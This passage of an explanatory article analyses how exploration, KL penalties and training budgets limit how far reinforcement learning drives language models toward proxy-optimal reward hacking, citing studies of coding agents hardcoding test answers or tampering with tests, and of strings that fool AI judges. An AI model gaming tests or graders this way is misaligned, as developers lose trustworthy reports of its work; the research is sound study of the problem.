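# How Exploration, KL Penalties and Training Budgets Limit How Close Reinforcement Learning Gets to Proxy-Optimal Behavior

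## What it means to be close to proxy-optimal

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Companies that build language models use it late in training. They first used it to make chatbots that human raters preferred, and later to make models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools, where a program can often check the result.

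The score is rarely what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples in which user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Training on such a score can lead to reward hacking, which the US standards agency NIST describes as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". One way to predict where reward hacking leads is to ask which behavior would score highest, but trained models often stop short of that behavior, sometimes far short.

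### Policies, proxies and exploits

A policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities for each possible next action, given the task and everything that has happened so far. For a language model, an action is a token (a word or a piece of one). A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, and the true objective is what the developers want. An exploit is behavior that earns proxy reward without achieving the true objective.

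With $x$ for a training task, $y$ for a rollout and $R$ for the proxy reward, a policy $\pi$ has the expected proxy reward

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

and a proxy-optimal policy is any policy $\pi^*$ for which $J$ is as large as possible. "Any" matters, because there may be many of them, or none.

Reward hacking does not require a proxy-optimal policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable when some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. They proved that when all policies are allowed, every proxy is hackable except a constant one or one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects that standard as too restrictive and would reserve the term reward hacking for reasonable proxies whose optimization pushes the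 true reward below some threshold. The theorem shows that a harmful policy change is possible, not that training will produce it. Skalse and colleagues point out that many famous exploits were not optimal under their proxies, since reinforcement learning commonly settles on a suboptimal policy.

### A coding agent with three exploits

The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives programming tasks. A test suite grades each attempt, and the proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The agent can try to solve the task. It also has some propensity, a probability per rollout, for each of three exploits:

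- Exploit A: the program prints the expected output without computing it. The propensity is 1 in 1,000.
- Exploit B: the program ends early with a code that signals success, before any test can fail. The propensity is 1 in 100,000.
- Exploit C: the agent tampers with the test environment in four steps. Each step has probability 1/50 given the previous ones, so the propensity is $(1/50)^4$, or 1.6 in 10 million.

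Each exploit, if the agent completes it, earns a reward of 1. So does an honest solution.

Exploits A and C have real counterparts. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave commercial coding agents hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing script. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers to test cases in 0.7% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did, though it modified a test file before testing in 0.7%. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. The *EvilGenie* rates are for finished products, after whatever training their developers gave them, so they show that the behavior occurs but are little evidence of how common it was when training began.

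### One update

The kind of training at issue here is the policy gradient. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lightly adapted, one sampled action changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by an amount

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline, such as the average score. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula has terms only for actions the policy took, so an exploit absent from the rollouts is not rewarded directly. It can still gain or lose some probability as a side effect, because the same parameters produce all of the model's behavior.

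The remaining choice is the baseline. The algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which much current reasoning training uses, samples several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

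Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are honest and fail, and one uses exploit A and passes. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the exploit gets an advantage of about 2.65 (2.47 in implementations that use the sample standard deviation) and each honest failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight attempts had passed, each passing attempt would have received an advantage of only 1. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the whole exploiting attempt becomes more likely, including any incidental remarks in it.

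If the task is easy enough that the seven honest attempts pass along with the exploit, all eight rewards equal 1. No attempt beats the mean, so the group produces no update, and training neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for pass/fail rewards. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the update points from the average failing attempt toward the average passing one, with a strength of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, that is 0.5 when four attempts pass, 0.33 when one does, and zero when all or none do. A lone success therefore gets a large advantage, but its group moves the model less than an evenly split group would. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so produce no update.

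### Close in reward, close in behavior

A policy is close to optimal in reward when its expected proxy reward is only slightly below the maximum. It is close in behavior when it takes roughly the same actions as some particular optimal policy, with roughly the same probabilities. People often treat these as the same thing, which is a mistake when rewards are pass/fail.

Dymetman (2026) shows why in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Once a checker accepts at least two different outputs, infinitely many policies reach the maximum reward. A policy that always gives the same accepted answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all accepted answers. The training signal doesn't separate these policies because, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, it depends on whether a sampled output passes and not on how the policy divides its probability among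 passing outputs. For the coding agent, a policy that always solves the task honestly is proxy-optimal, as is one that always uses exploit A, or any mixture of the two. A policy that passes 98% of the time is within 0.02 of the maximum reward, yet it may never have produced exploit C.

A toy example from Dymetman shows that one policy can be closer to optimal than another in reward but much further from a particular optimal policy in behavior. There are five possible outputs, of which the checker accepts three. The optimal policy used for comparison is the starting model restricted to its accepted outputs. One candidate passes 93% of the time and differs from that optimum in 7% of its probability. Another passes 98% of the time but differs in 54%, because it puts 88% of its probability on a single output.

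However, a policy that usually passes is close to some proxy-optimal policy. Removing its failures and scaling up its successes until their probabilities sum to one makes it proxy-optimal, and moves only the probability that was on failures. A policy with a 98% pass rate is therefore within 2% of an optimal policy in behavior as well as in pass rate. But it is almost as far as possible from the policy that always performs exploit C. A claim that a model is near or far from the proxy optimum means little unless it specifies which optimum and which distance measure.

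Honest work sometimes cannot earn full marks, although everything above assumes it can. Nine of the problems that Gabor and colleagues used had faulty tests. One problem asked for any pair of integers meeting a condition that many pairs satisfy, but its test accepted only one arbitrary pair. The three agents hardcoded answers on four, three and two of these nine problems (44%, 33% and 22%). With so few problems, the exact rates mean little, but the jump from around 1% is what we would expect if agents exploit more where honest work cannot pass. Agents also have more to gain from exploits when tasks are too hard for them to solve honestly. If the coding agent can honestly solve only 60% of its tasks, its reward is 0.4 short of the maximum, and an exploit that works on every task would close the whole gap.

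An open-ended score, such as points in a game or the speed of a program, may have no maximum. Dymetman notes that when a reward never attains a highest value, no optimal policy exists. Even when one exists, nobody may know how far a trained policy is from it. Skalse and colleagues cite the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had studied for years. In 2021 another group found a policy that turned cartwheels and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The earlier policies that had looked good were far from optimal, but researchers could not have told this from their scores. If the coding agent's reward were the measured speed of its program, tampering with the clock might beat the best legitimate program by a similarly large margin, and a model that had never tried it would look well trained.

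### Where the gap comes from

The simplest reason a policy misses a high-scoring exploit is that it never samples it. This is true of Exploit C at the start of training, and of many real exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied nonsense answers, such as a lone opening bracket, that fool AI judges into marking a math problem correct. They checked 174,760 responses from a small language model for 14 families of such answers and found 19 instances. When they trained that model without first planting examples of the trick, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps.

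Sampling an exploit a few times is not enough to make it common either, because each update changes the probabilities only a little. In the runs where Lyu and colleagues had planted examples and exploitation took off, the exploited pattern had already appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. If a run ends before that point, the policy still seldom uses the exploit, even though it has earned reward from it. Longer training would change that, provided the exploit kept earning more reward than the average of its group.

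A developer can also make an exploit unprofitable by charging the policy for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model that training started from. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The sum is large when $P$ puts much of its probability on outputs that are very unlikely under $Q$, so the penalty is largest when training makes a rare exploit common. Training with this penalty optimizes a trade-off between reward and closeness to $Q$, so more steps will not bring the model to the proxy optimum. Many developers now omit the penalty, and Lambert reports that they often turn it off entirely when training for reasoning.

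Finally, the model may be unable to carry out the exploit. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, Claude Code cheated outright on three of the 145 sound problems, and on two of those it still failed the visible tests. Rogero describes a newer case in which Anthropic examined attempts by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key of a web-browsing test; two succeeded and sixteen failed. Inability is easy to confuse with low propensity, since either one leaves the exploit out of the results. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, separated the two by testing models with and without an instruction to look for exploits. Two open models fine-tuned on examples of exploits faced 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, one still exploited in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. The second model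 was therefore able to exploit far more often than it usually did, but both models missed most of the exploits even when looking for them.

Under the proxy reward, a botched exploit is worse during training than no exploit. It scores 0, and if any other attempt in its group passes, it gets a negative advantage. The update then makes that attempt less likely, even though a competent version of the same exploit would have earned the full reward.

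## How sampling decides which exploits are reinforced

When a language model chooses its next action, it computes a raw score called a logit for each candidate and turns the logits into probabilities. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, worked out how one policy-gradient update changes those logits. If the policy sampled action $a$ and the attempt got advantage $A$, the logit $z_v$ of each candidate $v$ changes by

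$$\Delta z_v\;\propto\;A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=a]-p_v\big),$$

where $p_v$ is the candidate's current probability and $\mathbf{1}[v=a]$ is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. The sampled action moves by $A(1-p_a)$. Every other candidate moves by $-A\,p_v$, which is next to nothing for a candidate with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The reward that an unsampled candidate would have earned does not appear in the formula. A perfect exploit and a useless string with the same probability therefore change by the same amount until the policy samples one of them.

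Averaging over everything the policy might sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]\;\propto\;p_v\,(A_v-\bar A),$$

where $A_v$ is the advantage that $v$ gets when the policy samples it and $\bar A$ is the policy's average. So the expected push on an exploit is its propensity times how much better it scores than the policy's usual behavior. If one exploit is a hundred times rarer than another, it gets a hundredth of the push, even if both earn full reward.

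The probabilities of unsampled candidates still shift slightly, because all the probabilities have to sum to one. When an update makes a failed action less likely, most of the freed probability usually goes to the alternative that was already most likely, so a rare exploit gains little when other behavior fails. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits an update into sampled and unsampled parts. It shows that the unsampled part can help or hurt good actions, depending on how well the sampled actions did overall, and that this part shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. Both analyses treat each choice separately. In a real network, shared parameters add further side effects, but those also come from the rewards of sampled behavior.

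### The chance of a first sighting

If an exploit has propensity $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the chance of sampling it at least once in $n$ rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and the expected number of sightings is $np$. The same expression gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds.

Suppose the coding agent trains for 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, for a total of 76,800. Exploit A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, so we expect to see it about 77 times, or roughly once every four steps, and it is practically certain to appear at least once. Exploit B has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so we expect 0.77 appearances, and the chance of seeing it at least once is about 54%. Two otherwise identical runs would differ about half the time in whether B appeared at all. Raising the chance of seeing B to 95% would require about 300,000 rollouts,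 or nearly 1,200 steps, and exploit C is about sixty times rarer than B.

The odds within a single group are much lower. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example limited to the first token of a response. Even at a sampling temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities, the twentieth most likely first token has a probability of about 0.0018, so a group of eight attempts has about a 1.4% chance of including it.

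These calculations simplify by treating propensity as the same on every task and constant during training. Suppose exploit B works on only one task in 10,000, where the policy uses it 10% of the time. The expected number of occurrences is still 0.77, but they cluster in the same groups of eight, so the chance of seeing at least one falls to about 42%. Propensity can also change during training. Peng and colleagues tracked token probabilities during GRPO training and found that the most likely token became more probable while plausible alternatives became less so. An exploit that has not yet appeared may therefore become rarer as training reinforces the model's usual honest behavior.

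### Why one sighting is not enough

Suppose exploit B does turn up once, and earns a reward. Many training algorithms limit how far an update can raise the probability of any one token. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, gives the arithmetic for the usual limit of 20%: an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit makes no difference to an action that already has a probability of 0.9. A 20% increase would take exploit B from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000. Even in a complete further run of 76,800 rollouts, the expected number of sightings would still be below one. (The limit applies to each token, so an exploit that depends on several unlikely tokens could gain more.)

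Some evidence also suggests that rare successes are reinforced less than they should be. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that GRPO rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions, although nothing in its objective favors likely ones. The paper tentatively attributes this to a bias in the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes.

### Predicting which exploit takes off first

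Lyu and colleagues measured how many rewarded sightings it takes for an exploit to spread, and tested whether one can predict which exploit will get there first. Their setting was math problems graded by an AI judge that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. For each type of nonsense answer they calculated an exposure score before training,

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\mathrm{FPR},$$

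where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is the measured propensity, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, here the share of problems on which it accepts that nonsense answer as correct. Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step and a grader that always accepts them, exploit A has an exposure of 0.26 and exploit B of 0.0026.

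*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the source of 13 of the 14 families of nonsense answers, which include random characters, instructions addressed to the grader, fake system messages, and bare claims that the answer is correct. The fourteenth consists of phrases that open a solution and then stop, such as "Thought process:". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges would accept these. Lyu and colleagues tested one fixed string from each family on 471 problems with each of seven judges. They chose four core judges that ranged from very easy to almost impossible to fool, and used the other three to check whether the findings generalized.

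The 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely produced these strings on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them more often, using 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by the nonsense strings. Each family of strings made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three versions so that every family had each dose once. The dose changes how often the policy produces a string but not how often the judge accepts it, which separates the two components of exposure.

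Each of the 36 main runs had 300 steps of 256 rollouts, the same size as the coding agent's run above. Twenty-four runs paired each of the four core judges with each of three seeded policies, on both a hard and an easy set of problems. Nine used the other three judges on the hard problems, and three were unseeded controls. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. The researchers counted an exploit as having taken off when the share of outputs that used it successfully had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row, and they defined onset as the first of the two.

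An exploit took off in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first to take off was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of the exploit's propensity and the judge's false-positive rate on it. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither. The table shows the number of runs in which each score ranked the first exploit to take off highest, and includes ten more runs for which the researchers recorded predictions before training.

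| Runs | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs in which an exploit took off | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with only two seeded patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

For the ten later runs, the researchers chose cases where exposure disagreed with one of the other scores, so the last two rows do not show how often those scores fail in general. In one pair of seeded patterns, the policy claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed its answer in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. In 0.6% of responses, the policy gave an empty explanation of why its answer was correct, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The algorithm claim had an exposure of 3.3 rewarded responses per step, compared with 1.4 for the empty explanation, and it began spreading rapidly first.

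The false-positive rate alone predicts whether a pattern will take off almost as well as exposure does. If we pick one pattern that took off and one that did not from the core runs, the one that took off has the higher exposure about 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time. Exposure helps most in predicting which of several bad flaws the policy will exploit first.

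Sampling also explains a puzzling result from Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a judge to be more accurate. A policy exploited the improved judge but not the original, even though the original was easy to fool in static tests. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The improved judge accepted a lone opening bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and accepted "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in one. A judge can be more accurate on ordinary answers and still accept the particular strings that a policy produces more often.

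### How long it took

The 234 to 804 rewarded responses that these exploits had collected before onset span a fairly narrow range, considering how much the exposures differed. If an exploit needs a few hundred rewards to take off, one with twice the exposure should take off in about half the time. That is roughly what happened. Across the 12 runs, the onset step $t$ followed

$$t\approx\frac{280}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}},$$

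so an exposure of 2 corresponds to about step 140 and an exposure of 4 to about step 70. In the main runs nothing with an exposure below 1.92 took off. The formula also did well on new runs: in all nine later runs where exposure had identified the right exploit, onset fell inside the predicted 90% window.

By this measure, exploit A would probably not take off, even though the agent would almost certainly sample it, about 77 times in the run. In the main runs, reinforcement increased the rate at which the leading exploits were rewarded to up to 2.6 times its initial value. Even at 2.6 times its initial rate, A would finish with about 200 rewards, fewer than the lowest count at which any exploit took off. The formula predicts that A would take off at around step 1,100.

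That number should not be applied to other training setups, though. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes rewarded behavior spreading much faster. The company asked a model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Midnight" started in 1.6% of stories and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 48% when the run ended at step 100. With 128 rollouts per step, "copper" had an initial exposure of about 0.4, and the formula above gives more than 700 steps for that exposure. The most likely reason for the difference is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was 100 times higher in Prime Intellect's runs.

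Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rare ones are only slower. This is right in principle, since any exploit with a nonzero propensity will turn up eventually, but in a run with a fixed budget, an exploit that is slow enough never becomes common. The experiment also did not test anything very rare. All six starting frequencies are whole multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single occurrence. A word with exploit B's propensity would have had about a 12% chance of appearing at all in a run of that length.

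### Without seeding

Nothing took off in the three control runs by Lyu and colleagues, which used the same fine-tuning without the nonsense strings. The original policy produced only 19 nonsense answers. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, their total exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times less than that of any exploit that took off first. In another run, the unseeded policy trained against one of the judges that were easier to fool and produced five of the nonsense answers in 76,800 rollouts, but none spread.

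EleutherAI ran into a similar problem with code. Its researchers built about 750 programming problems around 26 types of exploit, put hints in the problem descriptions, and trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. They tried many variations of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Unseeded policies have found exploits in other settings. Zhao and colleagues discovered the "Thought process:" trick because one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to empty introductions of fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them. Many honest solutions begin with an introduction, so a policy can produce this exploit just by stopping early, which may be why the policy found it without seeding. The policy that exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was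 also unseeded.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also altered the judge and left the policy alone. They added a bonus for one arbitrary feature, such as blessing phrases or self-praise, to an ordinary quality score. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the responses in the other two settings, but they did not test this. Exploitation began late when the feature tended to appear in bad answers and early when it appeared about as often in good ones. This makes sense because early training reinforces good answers along with whatever else is in them. A feature can therefore become more or less common during training for reasons unrelated to the bonus, and a measurement taken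 before training would miss this change.

The exposure score succeeded in a narrow setting, in which Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy in short runs on math problems with integer answers. The 12 runs in which an exploit's use rose sharply started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. To seed exploits, the researchers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with nonsense strings in the main runs, but only 3% to 3.8% in the runs with two patterns. Real training data may contain exploits in different proportions.

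More importantly, all 14 patterns were already known. Nobody can calculate the exposure of an exploit they have not thought of, and a larger policy might find one. Even known exploits are difficult to measure when they are rare. EleutherAI studied a model that was learning coding exploits through fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The researchers tried to estimate how likely the model was to produce them by starting it off with exploit-related reasoning and correcting for how unlikely that start was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to about 100,000. One reason was that most early exploits seemed accidental. Of 56 that the researchers examined at one early checkpoint, 62.5% came from reasoning with no exploit-related words.

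### Blocking one exploit

A developer who audits a judge would naturally fix its worst flaw first. Lyu and colleagues simulated such a fix by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of the repeats, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The same exploit took off first as in the original runs, because the blocked pattern had never had the highest exposure.

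In the other two runs, they blocked the exploit that had taken off first, and a different one took its place. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Fixing a single flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if other exploits have similar exposure.

In the ten later runs, the only prediction that failed was about one of these replacements. The researchers had expected fake system messages to take over because they had the highest remaining exposure, but the messages never spread. The judge accepted them 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% acceptance rate for the policy's ordinary outputs, so sampling them earned little extra reward.

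### Why hard prompts mattered

The same comparison with ordinary outputs explains the largest effect in the study, that of problem difficulty. The two runs in each of twelve pairs differed only in whether they used hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, or easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. An exploit took off on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat on the easy problems.

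With groups of eight, a rewarded response gets the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. Early in training, the judges that the policy could fool accepted about 21% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. This gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. In the extreme case the exploit is the only success in its group. Such a group moves the model less than an evenly split one, as Bay and Yearick's formula implies, but the whole positive part of the update goes to the exploit. In an evenly split group, four successful attempts share it.

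Failed exploits matter too. If the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time, its average advantage is about

$$\frac{0.61-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The pattern's average advantage is about +1 on the hard problems, where $q=0.21$. It is slightly negative on the easy problems, where $q=0.64$, so training would gradually discourage the pattern there even though it often earned a reward. When Lyu and colleagues weighted propensity by average advantage, the score separated the patterns that took off from the rest slightly better than exposure did. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

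In Prime Intellect's experiment, the secret word took over fastest, in 38 steps, when the official task was nearly impossible, which fits the results above. But it also spread quickly when the task was trivially easy (47 and 51 steps), and most slowly when the model could gradually improve at the task (58 and 77 steps). The reward design probably explains the difference. For Lyu and colleagues, an honest correct answer already earned full marks, so an exploit could not raise the score. Prime Intellect gave the secret word its own share of the score, so once every attempt solved an easy task, only the word made their scores differ. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace honest work, but not against those that earn extra reward on top of it.

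### Later takeovers

Once an exploit began to spread in these runs, it usually displaced all other behavior. The same can happen with behaviors that aren't exploits. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained math models from scratch and found that reinforcement learning consistently converged on one dominant style of output, which it amplified from the pretraining data. Peng and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which six different sequences of three choices earned the same reward, and the policy trained with GRPO put nearly all its probability on one of them.

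The crowding-out also raises the acceptance rate that another pattern needs in order to spread. At the start of a run on hard problems, the judge accepts perhaps a fifth of responses, and any pattern that beats that average can spread. Once an exploit with a 61% acceptance rate fills most of each group, the average approaches 61%. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time would have spread at the start, but now it becomes less common. A new pattern can displace the current exploit only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still samples it.

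In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, another exploit spread after the first, and in each case the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first. Exposure before training did not predict these takeovers well, since some of the later exploits started with exposures of only 0.9 to 1.5.

Two runs with the pair of patterns described earlier, the claim about an advanced algorithm (accepted 61% of the time) and the empty explanation (accepted 90% of the time), ended with different exploits. In one run, use of the claim rose sharply at step 50, but the policy still produced some empty explanations. These became much more common at step 70 and had replaced the claim by step 300. In the other run, use of the claim rose sharply at step 60 and the policy stopped producing empty explanations. It kept using the claim until the end of training, although empty explanations would have earned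 about 50% more reward.

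## Why exploits that take many steps are harder to find

Exploit C is the rarest of the coding agent's exploits because the agent must take four unlikely steps in a row. If an exploit has $L$ steps, and $p_i$ is the probability of step $i$ once the agent has taken the earlier ones, the propensity is

$$p=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_L.$$

For exploit C this probability is $(1/50)^4$, or 1 in 6.25 million. We expect the exploit to appear about 0.012 times in 76,800 rollouts, so only about one run of that size in 80 would include it. A run a thousand times larger would include it about 12 times, still far fewer than 234, the smallest number of times any exploit had been rewarded before taking off in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A fifth step of the same kind would make the exploit another 50 times rarer.

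Small increases in the probability of each step also multiply. If the agent became five times as likely to take each step, exploit C would become 625 times as common, and an ordinary run would include it nearly eight times. The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose the agent takes the first step 1 time in 50, but then usually sees what it leads to and takes each of the other three steps half the time. The propensity is then 1 in 400, which makes exploit C more common than exploit A.

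An exploit is harder to find when it requires the model to depart from its usual behavior at more points, so length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A language model might write a thousand tokens to carry out a single step, but if each token has a probability of 99.9% given the ones before it, the model will produce the whole passage about 37% of the time.

### When each step pays

An exploit with many steps is easier to find if the agent earns some reward along the way. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, and each step of exploit C disables a quarter of the tests. The first step then earns 0.25, and the agent takes it in about 1,536 of the 76,800 rollouts, or five times per training step. Once training has made the first step routine, the second appears about five times per training step, and the same pattern repeats for the third and fourth. Finding all four steps at once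 takes 6.25 million rollouts on average, while finding them one after another takes about 50 each, plus the training needed to make each one common. In the setting of Lyu and colleagues, an exploit with an exposure of 5 began to spread rapidly at around training step 50, so four such stages could plausibly fit into a run of a few hundred training steps.

GRPO can reinforce a partial exploit as strongly as a complete one, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If seven honest attempts score 0 and a partial exploit scores 0.25, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. This works only while honest attempts do badly. If two of the seven honest attempts pass every test, the group's mean is 0.28, and the partial exploit gets a negative advantage.

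With a pass/fail reward, three of the four steps earn nothing extra, and training can discourage them as it does any botched exploit.

In two well-known cases from games, long exploits emerged where simpler behavior already earned reward. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy instead of a policy gradient. The method makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network, lets each play the game, and combines the best 50 into the next network. Each copy keeps its alterations for the whole game, so the method tries out altered strategies instead of altered single moves.

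In the game Q\*bert, one of three long training runs found a bug. The agent finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. Instead of advancing, the game made the platforms blink, and the agent collected close to a million points. The researchers could not explain why. The agent had to complete a level before it could trigger the bug, but it earned points throughout that level.

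Finding the bug took both time and luck. A fifth of the way through training, the best of the three runs averaged 8,000 points. Two of the runs never found the bug and finished at about 16,700 and 5,100. Even the network that had found it scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. In another game, Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the sea floor and shooting until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think such strategies are hard to escape because they are easy to reach and score much better than random play.

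The second case took far longer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

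OpenAI wrote on its web page about the project, *emergent tool use*, that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. Box surfing exploited the physics rather than the reward, since it did achieve the seekers' objective. But it shows how a long sequence of actions can become reachable. The seekers had learned to climb ramps when that was enough to win, and they needed a new trick only after the hiders had locked the ramps. Box surfing would not have appeared in a run half as long.

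### Why larger samples are not enough

Even if a developer could remove sampling noise by averaging over unlimited rollouts, the update would point only very weakly toward exploit C. The exploit adds $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ to the expected reward, so the benefit of making any one step slightly more likely is proportional to the product of the other three probabilities, which is 8 in a million. Making the first step more likely helps little because the agent will probably not complete the rest, and the same change to the last step helps little because the agent hardly ever gets that far.

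Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, formalized this as a theorem about a chain of $H+2$ states. The agent always starts at one end. In each state, one of its four actions moves it forward a state and the other three move it back. The only reward is 1, for taking the forward action in the last state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, so the agent effectively looks about $H$ steps ahead.

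Suppose the agent chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state. It then steps back more than three times as often as it steps forward, and each added state makes the far end at least three times harder to reach. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for long chains, the size of the exact gradient is at most

$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^{H/4},$$

while the policy falls short of the best achievable value by at least about $(H+1)/8$. With $H=600$, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$ and the shortfall is at least 75. Many of the higher derivatives are just as tiny, so methods that look at the curvature of the reward would not easily find a way out either. With sampled rollouts, the estimated gradient would simply be zero.

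An update this small usually means that training has finished. Here it means that the agent almost never visits the place where the reward is. To tell the two situations apart, Agarwal and colleagues use the distribution mismatch coefficient,

$$\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

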